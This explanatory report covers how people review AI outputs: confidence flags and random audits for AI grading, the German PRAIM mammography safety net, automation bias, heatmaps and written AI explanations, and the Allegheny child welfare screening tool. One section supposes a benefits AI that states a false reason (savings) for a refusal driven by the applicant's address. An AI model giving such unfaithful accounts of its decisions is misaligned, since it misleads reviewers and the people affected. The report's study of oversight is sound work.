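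Changing the prompt revealed more disagreement. Across eight versions of the task, 291 questions received different labels, and flagging those for a person to review would have covered just under half of the main version's errors. But another 191 questions received the same label in all eight versions, and that label differed from the human one. Some of these differences may be the coders' mistakes, since a question can reasonably fit two topics.

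Disagreement can also fill a reviewer's queue with trivial cases. *An Agentic AI System for Multi-Framework Communication Coding* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used two separate runs of GPT-4o to label conversations between doctors and patients. The review queue contained 1,722 cases of misaligned text or formatting problems and 1,291 in which the runs disagreed about the label itself.

### How people read a model's confidence

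A model can contain useful information about its own errors that the person reading its answer never sees. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured this gap with 301 people and three language models. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, without a confidence score, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

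The models' token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations increased their trust without helping them tell which answers were right.

The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's token probabilities, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those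 questions. An examiner with a rubric and a physics degree should be able to make better use of the same warning.

Showing more detail about the model's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no confidence information, while others saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Colouring uncertain words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People checked less when they saw scores for each reasoning step, opening a link on 32% of answers instead of 56%.

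The quality of the scores may explain part of this result. The researchers deliberately used ordinary confidence estimates, which are often too high for wrong answers, so participants may have had little to gain by following them. Still, people checked less without becoming more accurate, which is a concern for reviewers.

A high certainty score from the AI also makes people more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The type of explanation did not affect their confidence.

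General warnings cannot replace a signal about a particular answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment with 500 people seeking health information. Descriptions of the risks of language models lowered participants' trust in the models but did not make participants more confident about when to rely on them.

None of these experiments tested professional graders. A later section describes one that did, in which researchers planted errors in grades given to Greek teachers.

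### Confident errors and random audits

If a wrong answer has as high a confidence score as the right ones, any threshold high enough to flag it for review would flag the right answers too. In one of Kumaran's tests, a model gave more than 98% of its answers a confidence of 100, so almost any threshold would have flagged either nearly all of the answers or nearly none.

The same threshold can also flag far fewer outputs after a small change to the prompt. Yorke tested a rule that sends every output with a score below 0.99 to a person. With her main prompt, the rule flagged 36% of outputs, and about 16% of the unflagged ones still differed from the human labels. When the prompt asked the model to reason first, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the unflagged outputs were hardly more accurate than the full set. The scores in that version may have come from a token written before the final answer,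 so this result doesn't prove that reasoning makes a model overconfident. Still, a public body that used the rule and made this change to its prompt would have lost almost all of its human review.

Some grading errors come from unclear instructions, and the model may have no reason to report doubt about them. One question at the selection camp asked students to draw a thermodynamic cycle on a temperature-entropy graph. The rubric gave half a point for the correct shape but didn't describe how the lines should curve. In the first round, GPT-5.5 often gave the half point to drawings with the wrong curvature. After the researchers added the required curves to the rubric, the model stopped making this error in the cases they had identified. The first round had no confidence labels, so nobody knows whether a flag would have caught these errors.

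Examiners can estimate how many errors remain in the unflagged answers by grading a random sample of them. Pathak and colleagues could count the 87 large differences only because every part already had an official mark. In live use, examiners would mark only the flagged parts, so these differences would go unnoticed, just as cancers in Córdoba's unread mammograms would have gone undetected.

Suppose the examiners draw 200 of the 1,724 unflagged parts at random and grade them without seeing the AI's marks, so that those don't influence their own. If they find 10 large differences, the estimated rate p is 5%. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the sample size, or 3 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 2% and 8%, or roughly 35 to 140 wrong marks among the unflagged parts. Halving the margin would take four times as many parts, nearly half of those unflagged.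 Even if the sample of 200 contained no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 26 wrong marks.

Together, the 174 flagged parts and the 200 audited ones make up about a fifth of the grading. Checking them would show the examiners whether the flags miss too much to justify skipping the rest. But most of what the flags miss would stay uncorrected. If the sample contained 10 of the 87 large differences, the other 77 would remain. An audit therefore suits a practice test better than an olympiad, where each remaining error could deprive a student of a place.

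The examiners would also need to sample theory and experimental parts separately, because large differences were more than twice as common in the experimental parts and a single average would hide that. They would have to repeat the audit whenever the model, the prompt or the exam changed.

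## Breast screening in Germany: an alert when the radiologist and the AI disagree

A second judgement of the same case can expose errors that an AI makes with high confidence. German breast screening already uses double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman.

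Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied the use of an AI system in this process in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of the women, and neither radiologist used it for the other 201,079.

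### A tag before the reading and an alert after it

The system comes from the German company Vara and has two functions. The first tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist from which radiologists pick their next case, so they see the tag before they open the images. Vara set the threshold so that about 60% of examinations would get the tag.

The second function, the safety net, covers the 1.5% of examinations that the AI scores as most suspicious. The radiologist first reads the images without any marks or warnings. The system alerts her only if she calls the examination unsuspicious. It then marks the suspicious area, and she has to look again and accept or reject the suggestion. Unlike in the loan example, the alert prompts the radiologist to reconsider her own judgement rather than the AI's, but she still makes the decision.

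The order matters because a disagreement is informative only if the radiologist and the AI have judged the case separately. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first may adopt it, and then no disagreement appears. The experiment with 27 radiologists that the EDPS cites shows how strong this effect can be. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers invented the AI's suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the effect in routine work could be smaller.

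People who see an AI's answer first do not always defer to it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed first readings by either a person or an AI. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading by the AI as a wrong reading by a person. But even a sceptical radiologist's reading is not independent if they have seen another reading first.

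The safety net lets the radiologist judge independently only on examinations the AI finds suspicious. Most examinations are tagged normal, and the radiologist sees that tag from the start. The alert warns of a possible missed cancer but never of an unnecessary recall.

### From 3,959 suspicious scores to 204 cancers

| Step in the AI group | Examinations | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
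| All women | 260,739 | |
| AI score high enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert shown after a radiologist found nothing suspicious | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Recall | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer | 204 | 38% |

Holding alerts until the radiologist had made her judgement eliminated 1,726 of them (44% of the total). Most of these would have flagged something she had already reported. The remaining alerts appeared in about 1 in 117 examinations.

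At least 9% of the alerts shown were right: 204 of the 2,233 led to a cancer diagnosis. That is lower than the 14% precision in the loan example, yet the radiologists accepted almost half of the alerts. Accepting an alert has little consequence, because it only sends the case to the consensus conference, where about half of the accepted cases ended without a recall. The alerts were also rare enough that a radiologist could take each one seriously.

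Of the 204 cancers, 142 were invasive and 61 were in situ. Eisemann and colleagues write that all of them would have been missed without the alert. This may be too strong, because two radiologists read each examination and a suspicion from either one leads to a conference. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

The alert's true precision depends on the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. Some of the women in those cases may have had a cancer that appeared later, and the researchers plan to check after two to three years of follow-up. Confirming that an alert was false can take even longer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, looked at examinations with high AI scores that both radiologists had cleared. It counted a woman as free of cancer only after two more clean screening rounds.

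An accepted alert doesn't prove that the radiologist saw the cancer either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiologists in training read mammograms, then reassessed them with an AI. They sometimes changed their classification of an image because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. In PRAIM, the consensus conference gave several radiologists a chance to catch an alert that someone had accepted on trust.

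Examinations that triggered the safety-net alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert and 16 seconds for those with a normal tag. If each alert added 69 seconds, the difference between the first two medians, the 2,233 alerts would have added about 43 hours of reading time, or 13 minutes per cancer found. The actual total could be higher, because a few long readings can raise it without changing the median.

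### The 20 cancers with a normal tag

The AI tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists overrode the tag for 8,032 of them and sent these to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. About 1% of these recalls found cancer, compared with 38% of recalls that followed an accepted alert.

The "normal" tag may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. The AI scored the control group's mammograms too, and would have tagged 107,164 of them as normal. Radiologists reading without the AI found 25 cancers among these, or 0.23 per 1,000. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the mammograms tagged normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36.

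This difference could be due to chance, to differences between the radiologists in the two groups, or to radiologists looking less carefully at images tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag might put automation bias to good use by discouraging unnecessary recalls. The raw counts don't show this benefit, since the recall rate for these low-scoring examinations was higher in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000) than in the control group (10.8 per 1,000).

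The researchers also calculated the results if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The AI group would have missed the 20 cancers, but its adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, with 15% fewer recalls. Vara's *PRAIM*, a company page about the study, presents leaving these examinations unread as a practical option for programmes short of radiologists. The women with tagged examinations would then depend on the AI alone, as under the Córdoba method.

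### Radiologists who switched software

Unlike MASAI, PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's software or their usual program. Some used Vara's software to read all the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest.

They had practical reasons. Vara's software could not enlarge all four images at once until the company added that function during the study. Radiologists' marks also transferred poorly between programs, which made consensus conferences awkward when colleagues used different ones. As a result, difficult cases were more common in the control group.

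Because of the switching, radiologists also saw no safety-net alert for 3,140 examinations in the control group that had scores high enough to trigger one. If these alerts had led to cancer diagnoses at the same rate as in the AI group, radiologists would have found about 160 more cancers.

Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for the switching. For each set of radiologists, they estimated the probability p of using the AI, separately for examinations with and without a normal tag. Examinations read with the AI were given weight 1 − p, and those read without it weight p. For example, if two radiologists used the AI for 90% of their examinations tagged normal, each of those counted as 0.1 and each of the other 10% as 0.9. This gives the AI and non-AI groups equal total weight for each set of radiologists and type of examination.

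| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with the AI (95% confidence interval 5.7–30.8) and the recall rate was about the same. Without the adjustment, the gain in detection was less than half as large and the AI group had clearly more recalls.

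The adjustment is reasonable, and the result held up when the researchers tried other methods. When they tested their method with a placebo in place of the AI, it found a difference of only 0.8%, as it should. Still, no adjustment can fully replace random assignment. Vara's chief technology officer also co-wrote the paper, and more than half of the adjusted gain came from in situ cancers, some of which might never have caused harm.

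The count of 204 cancers after accepted alerts doesn't depend on the adjustment. It is about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0, so the safety net could account for most of the improvement.

### Other sources of disagreement

In PRAIM, a radiologist had to judge every case before her reading could be checked for disagreement with the AI's. A bank with 10,000 loan decisions might want a divergence signal because it can't afford to have a person judge each one, so it could compare the AI's output with something cheaper than human review.

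A second model could provide the signal, but its disagreement may show only that the case is hard, and people don't necessarily use that disagreement well. Mishra and colleagues cite research on detecting empathy in which models tended to disagree on examples that human annotators were also unsure about. They also cite an experiment in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI whether or not the AI was right.

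Running the same model several times is cheaper, but it reveals only the errors that vary between runs. When GPT-4o sorted questions to the UK prime minister, a small minority of its errors varied in this way.

A bank can also compare a system's current behaviour with its past behaviour, as the London researchers did with recall rates. Vara monitored its AI's predictions live during PRAIM. The company aimed for normal tags on 60% of examinations and safety-net scores on 1.5%, and the actual shares were 56.7% and 1.5%. If the share with safety-net scores had jumped to 5%, something would probably have been wrong with the software or the images, but the figure would not have shown which mammograms had the wrong score.

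A comparison with a baseline misses any error that was there from the start, because the baseline includes it. The baseline also has to be reset when the system changes, and Vara updated its AI models three times during the study.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between two judges is reassuring only if they would not make the same mistakes. If two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 100 wrong, their disagreement reveals only the first model's errors that the second does not share, which could be anywhere from none to all 100.

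| Invented example: 1,000 questions, 100 errors per model | Both wrong | Disagreements | First model's errors flagged | Wrong answers among those they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10 | 180 | 90 | 1.2% |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 55 | 90 | 45 | 6.0% |
| Identical errors | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |

When the models agree, the error rate falls from 10% to 1.2% if their errors are independent, but stays at 10% if their errors are identical. A reviewer who sees only the flagged cases can't tell the first two rows apart, because the first model is wrong in half of the disagreements in both. To find the errors that the models share, someone has to check cases where they agree.

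Models often share errors because they learned from the same data. If few of the training images show a rare type of cancer, two models trained on them may both miss it. Using one model twice is worse, since both answers come from the same training.

A radiologist and an AI can also miss the same cancers. Vara trained its AI partly on radiologists' reports and markings, so the AI could have learned to overlook what they overlooked. The company reduced this risk by using biopsy results and by checking later screening rounds before it treated an image as normal. But the radiologist and the AI still rely on the same X-ray, so neither can detect a cancer that doesn't show up on it.

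Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether radiologists allow for this overlap. They had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. Five chest specialists provided the standard for judging accuracy. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its estimates moved towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the estimates made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

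The researchers' explanation is that radiologists count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray is six times as likely in patients who have it as in those who don't. The shadow raises the odds from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. An AI that relies on the same shadow also gives 40%, so the radiologist has learned nothing new from it and should stay at 40%. If she treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by six again and gets 36:9, or 80%.

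Agarwal and colleagues fitted this formula to the radiologists' estimates:

log-odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (own log-odds)

A radiologist who correctly combined her own evidence with the AI's would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that she did not already have. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and radiologists counted all of the AI's evidence as new. They therefore gave the AI too little weight and also double-counted the evidence they shared with it. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would move from 40% to about 53%. The low weight makes the double-counting less harmful but doesn't remove it.

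The participants knew that the AI used only the X-ray, and they had seen 50 examples of its output. A first reading without the AI did not solve the problem either. In one version of the experiment, 35 radiologists assessed each case alone before they saw the AI's estimate, and their answers are part of the evidence for double-counting.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. A possible alternative, used in PRAIM, is to show the AI's judgement selectively. PRAIM's safety net never appears when the AI is uncertain, which is when the AI did harm in the chest X-ray experiment. But the AI also did harm in that experiment when radiologists were already confident that a condition was absent, and the safety net may interrupt radiologists when they are similarly confident.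 The consensus conference may make the interruption worthwhile, since it can reject a bad suggestion before a woman is recalled.

In the used-car experiment, GPT-5.1 produced both of the separate assessments of each car, so their agreement was not evidence that the advice was right. When the assessments agreed, showing them to people raised the share of correct advice they followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but also cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%.

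Mishra and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing such assessments only when they conflict and telling people what a conflict implies about the AI's reliability. PRAIM's safety net follows the first suggestion, although a radiologist who clears an image and gets no alert may still assume that the AI agrees.

### Choosing which disagreements to check

Alerting radiologists to every disagreement would have overwhelmed them. In PRAIM's AI group, 105,848 examinations had no normal tag, and about 24,300 of these went to a consensus conference. An alert for every examination that the radiologists cleared without a normal tag from the AI would have meant more than 80,000 alerts instead of 2,233. Vara limited the safety net to the highest scores, where a disagreement was most likely to mean a missed cancer.

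Setting the limit by the size of the disagreement doesn't always work. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied how to divide a person's time between parts of a single decision. Their example was the review of research papers, in which an AI scores ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and a person has time to judge only a few of them. In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking the person about one aspect is:

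value = β² × Var(H⊥)

H⊥ is the part of the person's score that the AI's scores can't predict, Var is its variance from paper to paper, and β is how strongly it affects the final decision. An aspect is worth a person's time only if Var and β are both large.

Suppose people give three papers 3, 5 and 7 points for clarity, while the AI gives them 6, 8 and 10. The AI is always three points too high, so anyone who knows this can subtract three to get the human scores without asking a person. For originality, people give the papers 4, 6 and 8, while the AI gives each one a 6. The average gap is smaller, but the AI's scores are useless for telling the papers apart. A person should therefore judge originality, even though the disagreement about clarity is larger.

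Tan and colleagues tested the rule by predicting the average review score, from 1 to 10, of each of 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Predictions from the scores of one AI, GPT-5-mini, were off by about 0.70 points. Adding human judgements on the three aspects that the rule selected reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as using human judgements on all ten (0.481). When people could judge only two aspects, choosing those with the largest expected disagreement gave an error 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than following the rule.

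The rule selected the same three aspects for every paper: the evidence for the claims, originality and significance. A fixed list would have worked as well, so an organisation that studies its past decisions may find it doesn't need a case-by-case signal for this purpose.

The test probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers had no human scores for the individual aspects, so they used a language model to extract them from the same written reviews that came with the overall scores. The rule also chose parts of a paper rather than whole cases, and nobody has tried it with reviewers at work.

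Such a rule can miss important aspects that rarely come up. The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which aspects a person must always judge, ask for the human judgement before showing the AI's reasons, and fully review a random sample of cases.

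## Clinical diagnosis and child welfare calls: reasons from the AI and reasons from the reviewer

When a radiologist and an AI disagree about a mammogram, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If the AI gave its reasons for calling an image suspicious, the radiologist could check them against the image, and that might show which one is wrong.

Some organisations also ask the reviewer for reasons, usually when she overrides the AI's recommendation. The AI's reasons should help her find its errors. Her own reasons let a supervisor, a court or the person affected check her decision, and having to give them may change what she decides.

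### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of AI-based medical software to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians who see that logic can catch a flawed model.

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

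The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, to set a baseline, and then six with an AI's rating of how likely each diagnosis was. The AI was reasonably accurate for three of the six, and the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted the patient's age. The researchers presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or over got high ratings. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another that diagnosed heart failure in overweight patients.

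About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the AI's rating. These were areas of the lung for an accurate model and bones for the age model, because bone density changes with age.

| Condition | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Accurate AI | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
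| Accurate AI with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased AI with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps raised accuracy by only 2.3 points when the AI was biased, close to the 1.5 points they added when it was accurate. If clinicians had recognised the biased ratings and ignored them, their accuracy would have risen by 11 points, back to about 73%. Most of the loss in accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

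Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on over-reliance, but the data are less definite. The 2.3-point improvement has a confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have made matters slightly worse or may have offset almost two thirds of the harm, though probably not all of it.

This was a favourable test for explanations, since the researchers had made the flaw obvious by having the model rely entirely on irrelevant parts of the X-ray. Even so, a clinician had to know that the colours marked what the model relied on, see that the spine and ribs are no evidence of pneumonia, and then discard the rating and return to her own judgement. A heatmap shows which areas a model used but not how they led to its rating, so the clinician has to work out the reasoning herself before she can find fault with it.

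The participants took the test online, were younger than clinicians in general and did not specialize in reading X-rays. But specialists don't necessarily gain more from heatmaps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw image explanations, but the increase from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

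The wider evidence in medicine is mixed. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of them on explanations or displays of uncertainty. Explanations or confidence scores improved understanding and diagnostic accuracy in 38 of the 53, and 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance, so at least seven found both.

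There is evidence that even an explanation of a wrong answer can help. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* examined how people without medical training understood radiology reports. In some cases where both the person and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation led the person to the right answer. The researchers think the explanations made people reflect on their own decisions. This could only work for people who had not already settled on an answer and who treated the explanation as something to think about.

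### Written reasons from a language model

Jabbour and colleagues tested image models whose explanations only highlighted parts of the image. A language model can write out an argument, which should be easier to follow. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such arguments on 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online.

Participants read what a tutor had said to a student after a maths problem and judged whether it was effective praise. Effective praise is specific and refers to the student's effort, so "good job" doesn't qualify. An early version of GPT-4 also judged each response and, depending on the condition, wrote its reasons, highlighted the words that met the standard, or both. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 80% of the time.

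| Trained tutors | Correct judgements | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Time per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | | | 6.7 seconds |
| Verdict only | 70.3% | 66.0% | 20.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| Verdict and written reasons | 72.6% | 75.0% | 15.6% | 10.3 seconds |
| Verdict and highlighting | 70.7% | 65.4% | 20.2% | 11.1 seconds |

The written reasons made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The people recruited online showed the same pattern and followed the AI more often than the tutors did. Neither kind of explanation improved accuracy significantly, and nobody did as well as the AI alone.

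In a signal detection analysis of the published averages, the tutors' sensitivity d′ (their ability to tell wrong advice from right) was about 0.41 with the verdict alone and 0.34 with written reasons. Their criterion c rose from 0.62 to 0.84, meaning they needed more evidence before overriding the advice. The reasons persuaded tutors to accept the advice more often but did not make them better at spotting errors.

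Persuasive written reasons help reviewers when the AI is usually right, but they could make reviewers' decisions worse when the AI is weak. In every 100 judgements, the reasons led tutors to accept about 4 more pieces of right advice and about 2 more pieces of wrong advice. If the reasons had the same effect on the shares of right and wrong advice that tutors accepted from a less accurate AI, they would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than about 64% of the time.

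GPT-4 is an old model by now. Newer models are right more often, but they also write more persuasively when they are wrong. In the 2026 used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people who saw assessments and explanations written by GPT-5.1 also overrode wrong advice less often.

### Charts that warned of bias in parole decisions

A reason can also concern the whole system rather than the case at hand. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without legal training decided whether to grant parole, using altered records from a US criminal justice dataset. They decided alone, with an AI's recommendation, or with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group and which inputs contributed to the bias.

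Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. People agreed with the AI in 59% of cases without the charts and 57% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The charts could hardly have improved accuracy, because the researchers produced them with a random number generator and made the AI's recommendations right exactly half the time.

Daish and colleagues report that people became fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points when participants decided alone to 17 with the AI and 11 with the charts. But each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers say a simulation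 before the study found no significant problem of this kind. Still, the reported improvement is about what chance alone would produce, so the study is weak evidence that such charts make decisions fairer.

Even an accurate chart would be of limited use as an override signal. A parole officer who learns that a system is harsher on Black candidates knows to be more careful with a whole group of recommendations, but doesn't know which of them are wrong.

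### Reasons that are cheaper to check than the decision

An AI's reason helps a reviewer when checking it takes less work than making the decision without it. A completed sudoku, for example, can be checked in a minute or two even if it took an hour to solve. In the tutoring task, tutors needed about 7 seconds to judge a response unaided and 10 seconds when they also had reasons to read, so careful checking could not have saved them time.

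The check also has to give different results for right and wrong outputs. Suppose a benefits office refuses 100 applications on an AI's advice, and 8 of the refusals are wrong. An officer takes 30 minutes to work through a file from the beginning, or 50 hours for all 100. Checking the AI's stated reasons takes 5 minutes a file. If the reasons fail the check in 6 of the 8 wrong refusals and 5 of the 92 right ones, the officer reworks 11 files, spends about 14 hours in total, and misses 2 wrong refusals.

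If the AI's reasons sound equally good in all 100 files, they don't help the reviewer decide which files to redo. She has to redo every file or trust the AI on all of them.

The form of the reason has a large effect on how easy it is to check. Imagine that the AI refuses a woman's application for housing support and writes:

> The applicant's finances, including her recent bank statements, show that she has enough savings to meet her current housing costs. Her income is modest, but her overall position does not meet the conditions for support.

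The paragraph is fluent and may be correct. But it gives no amount, no rule and no page, so an officer who wants to check it has to read the bank statements and look up the rules, which is most of the original work. A structured rationale for the same refusal could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The applicant has 11,800 euros in savings |
| Evidence and where to find it | Bank statement, page 3, closing balance |
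| Rule applied | Refuse if savings are above 10,000 euros |
| What would change the result | 1,800 euros or more of the balance not counting as savings |

The officer opens page 3 and finds the balance and a payment of 3,000 euros from the week before, labelled as overdue disability allowance. The office's rules don't count such payments as savings for the first year. The woman's savings are therefore 8,800 euros, and the refusal is wrong.

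The page reference took the officer to the right place, and the last field gave her something specific to look for. The form also makes some failures easy to spot. If the AI has invented a figure, the officer sees at once that page 3 doesn't contain it.

A form is less effective at revealing omissions. If the overdue payment had gone into the account months earlier, page 3 would have shown only a balance of 11,800 euros, and every entry in the form would have passed the check. An officer who only verifies what the AI cites will miss whatever it left out. She could catch some of these errors by asking the applicant or by reading a random sample of files in full.

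Neither Jabbour and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a form like this. The argument for it follows from the effort that checking takes, but reviewers might find a neatly completed form even more persuasive than a paragraph and check it less.

### Reasons that did not produce the output

A reason is faithful if it describes what led the system to its output. A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text, without checking it against the calculations behind the answer. If the model answers first, it then writes reasons that suit that answer. Even when it reasons first, the answer may depend on something missing from the reasoning.

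Suppose the benefits system learned from old decisions in which officers were stricter with applicants from one district. It refuses the woman partly because of her address, but gives her savings as the reason because refusal letters normally mention savings.

The office can test for this by changing one input at a time and rerunning the case. If the system still refuses when her savings are 8,800 euros, the savings were not the deciding reason, and the entry under "what would change the result" was false. If it approves her when only the address changes, the address mattered. The form helps because it includes a testable prediction, which the paragraph lacks.

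An unfaithful reason can still be useful in a single case. If the applicant's savings exceed the limit and the limit applies, the refusal is justified whatever produced it. Across many cases, though, the system might enforce the limit strictly in one district and fail to apply it in another. Every refusal would pass the officer's check, and someone would have to compare the districts to find the unfairness.

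A reason that accurately reflects how the AI decided may not help the reviewer, either. Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps correctly showed that the biased model relied on bones, but many clinicians still followed the model.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Child welfare is a good example of reasons that come from the reviewer, because reviewers there often depart from the AI's recommendation. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Workers decide whether to "screen in" a call, which sends a social worker to investigate the family, or to screen it out. The law requires them to investigate some calls, such as those about sexual abuse, but for most they use their judgement.

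In August 2016 Allegheny County gave the workers who screen child welfare calls a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) explains that the tool combines more than 100 factors from public records to calculate two scores from 1 to 20 for every child named in a call. One score estimates the risk that the child will be placed outside the home within two years if the county investigates, and the other estimates the risk of a new report within two years if it doesn't. Workers see only the highest score among all the children, with no reasons for it.

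A call is labelled "mandatory screen-in" if any child has a placement score of 18 or more. Screening in is then the default, but a worker can screen out the call with a supervisor's approval. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff screened in 61% of the labelled calls between December 2016 and November 2018.

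The county has since added a default in the other direction. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a later report from the department, describes a "low-risk protocol" that screens out a call by default if the score is 12 or lower and all the children are at least seven. Supervisors can override either default and "do so regularly".

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared workers' decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 11,802 calls on which workers had a choice. The share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for, but the mix of calls changed. Before the tool, workers investigated 58% of the calls that would have met the rule for high scores; afterwards, they investigated 71%. The score and the approval rule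 were introduced together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of seeing the score from the effect of having to ask a supervisor.

### Calls with the wrong score

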